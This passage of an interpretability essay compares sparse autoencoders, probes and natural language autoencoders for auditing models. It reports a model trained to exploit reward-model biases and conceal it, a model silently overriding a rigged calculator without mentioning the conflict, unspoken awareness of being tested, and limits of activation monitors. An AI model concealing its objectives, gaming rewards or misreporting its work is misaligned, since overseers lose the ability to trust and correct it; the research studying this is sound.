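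Marks objected that sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is complete. Even if an SAE captured everything in understandable latents, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which isn't mainly a question about SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to have people choose which latents a probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

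A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that a gap this clear suggests the SAE didn't find the right concepts. Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, because restricting a probe to a few latents can lower its performance whatever the dictionary contains.

The objection doesn't apply to another comparison in the same report, between a probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction and one trained on the raw activations. A perfect dictionary would reconstruct the activations exactly, so any difference between the probes must come from the residue. The table shows how much AUROC fell.

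| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A fall of 0.048 means the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, up from at most 0.1%. The residue therefore contained something that helped the probe generalise, but the reconstruction still contained nearly everything needed to classify familiar prompts. The probe may have relied on different cues in the reconstruction, and one trained on more varied prompts might close the gap. Training a probe on the residue alone would show more directly how much of the signal the residue contains.

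Results on other tasks are mixed. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Anthropic found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, using each latent's maximum activation over the whole prompt.

### Reading activations without a sparse dictionary

In the DeepMind result, the dictionary lost part of the signal, but a simple linear probe could still read the signal from the raw activations. A signal that a dictionary misses is therefore not necessarily hidden. The same applies to dense structure, since a probe doesn't need a signal to be rare.

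A probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature, from the claim that it is present in the activations up to claims that explain the model's computation, and they place a successful probe near the bottom. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on behaviour.

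The Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, because it translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original averages over many text positions, some of which are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, fits a separate linear map to each group and combines the maps with learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy groups. The result is still one linear map per layer, but it more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It could still miss information that no single word expresses, such as which entity an attribute belongs to.

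Another option is to study the model's own neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In image models with a better architecture, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in an early model.

Describing a model by its own neurons leaves no reconstruction error, so if Cammarata is right, much of the unexplained part is a by-product of training a second network to describe the first. But enumerative safety needs coverage of more than "most neurons", and understanding each neuron isn't the same as understanding what thousands of them do together. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

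### An audit of a planted objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) compared sparse and text-based tools in an audit with a known answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards texts from which the second network can rebuild the original vector. The text serves the same purpose as an SAE's list of active latents, but it isn't restricted to a fixed dictionary. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that people can read the text directly, while trained researchers have to interpret the output of sparse tools.

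The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

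The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and use different combinations of tools, and it succeeded if it established in its report that the target knew of the biases as a documented phenomenon.

Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the target's training data. Adding the SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate, whichever other tools the agents had. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but agents didn't find one for the concept of reward-model bias.

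The SAE probably missed the concept by accident, because its training data was generic text that didn't include the invented documents. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one whose data lacked the documents. Adding the right text would therefore help, but an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't know which text to add.

The comparison favours the NLA in one respect, because both of its networks start as copies of the target and so their weights already contained the fictitious study. The network that writes the text could have found only a hint of the concept in the activation and supplied the rest from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think the NLA draws out knowledge the target already has. The NLA's output is useful to an auditor either way, but it doesn't prove that the activation contained the concept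 and the SAE lost it. An NLA that started from an ordinary version of Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they found the fictitious study almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA. The layer also mattered, because NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

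NLAs don't solve the completeness problem. The ones in the study explained 60–80% of the variance, so they left about as much unexplained as many SAEs do. Their explanations also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes, and claims that recur across several tokens, are more often true.

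Sparse tools can help check such claims. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492, but it reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A circuit graph confirmed this by showing that latents for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem.

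### An unspoken sense of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't express. For each transcript, they read the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 resulting texts referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

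As expected, the measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards a representation of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried, although some differences were within noise.

This is good evidence that a model can represent a suspicion without expressing it, but not that the suspicion is dense. If an NLA could read the suspicion on more than 10% of a transcript's tokens, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such token over 99% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$). So in transcripts that didn't count as aware, the suspicion was either rarer than that or unreadable to the NLA.

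The NLA may miss signs that a model is aware of being tested. On the blackmail test, it found this awareness less often than the model expressed it. Even for tokens next to a written suspicion, the NLA texts showed no sign of it. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a model believes a situation is real.

### How much completeness oversight needs

Marks doubts that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than approximate interpretability. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and partial versions should already be useful. He attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, where unexplained parts of the model matter most.

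He expects more value when researchers know what worries them but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model's answers might reflect what it represents as true or what it predicts a person believes. If the two agree on every question that researchers can label, a linear probe trained on those labels can't learn to tell them apart. A dictionary with separate latents for the two could help, even if it left much of the rest of the model unexplained.

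Marks's practical example is a classifier that relied on gender when it shouldn't have. Researchers removed the latents they judged to be about gender, without labelled data on gender. However, deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the general problem would arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

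The largest interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because current safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Claude models have misbehaved towards real people and systems, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Newer models also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written output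 less useful for monitoring.

Urgency alone could justify the change, so the announcement isn't evidence that full decomposition is impossible. It also doesn't present the new tools as a complete replacement. Anthropic already bases production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Combining tools should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same mechanisms. If two tools each miss 30% of planted mechanisms independently, together they miss only 9%. If they share a weakness, such as reading a layer where the signal is absent, the second tool adds much less. Audits with planted objectives can measure this overlap if researchers record which mechanisms each tool misses as well as its overall success rate.
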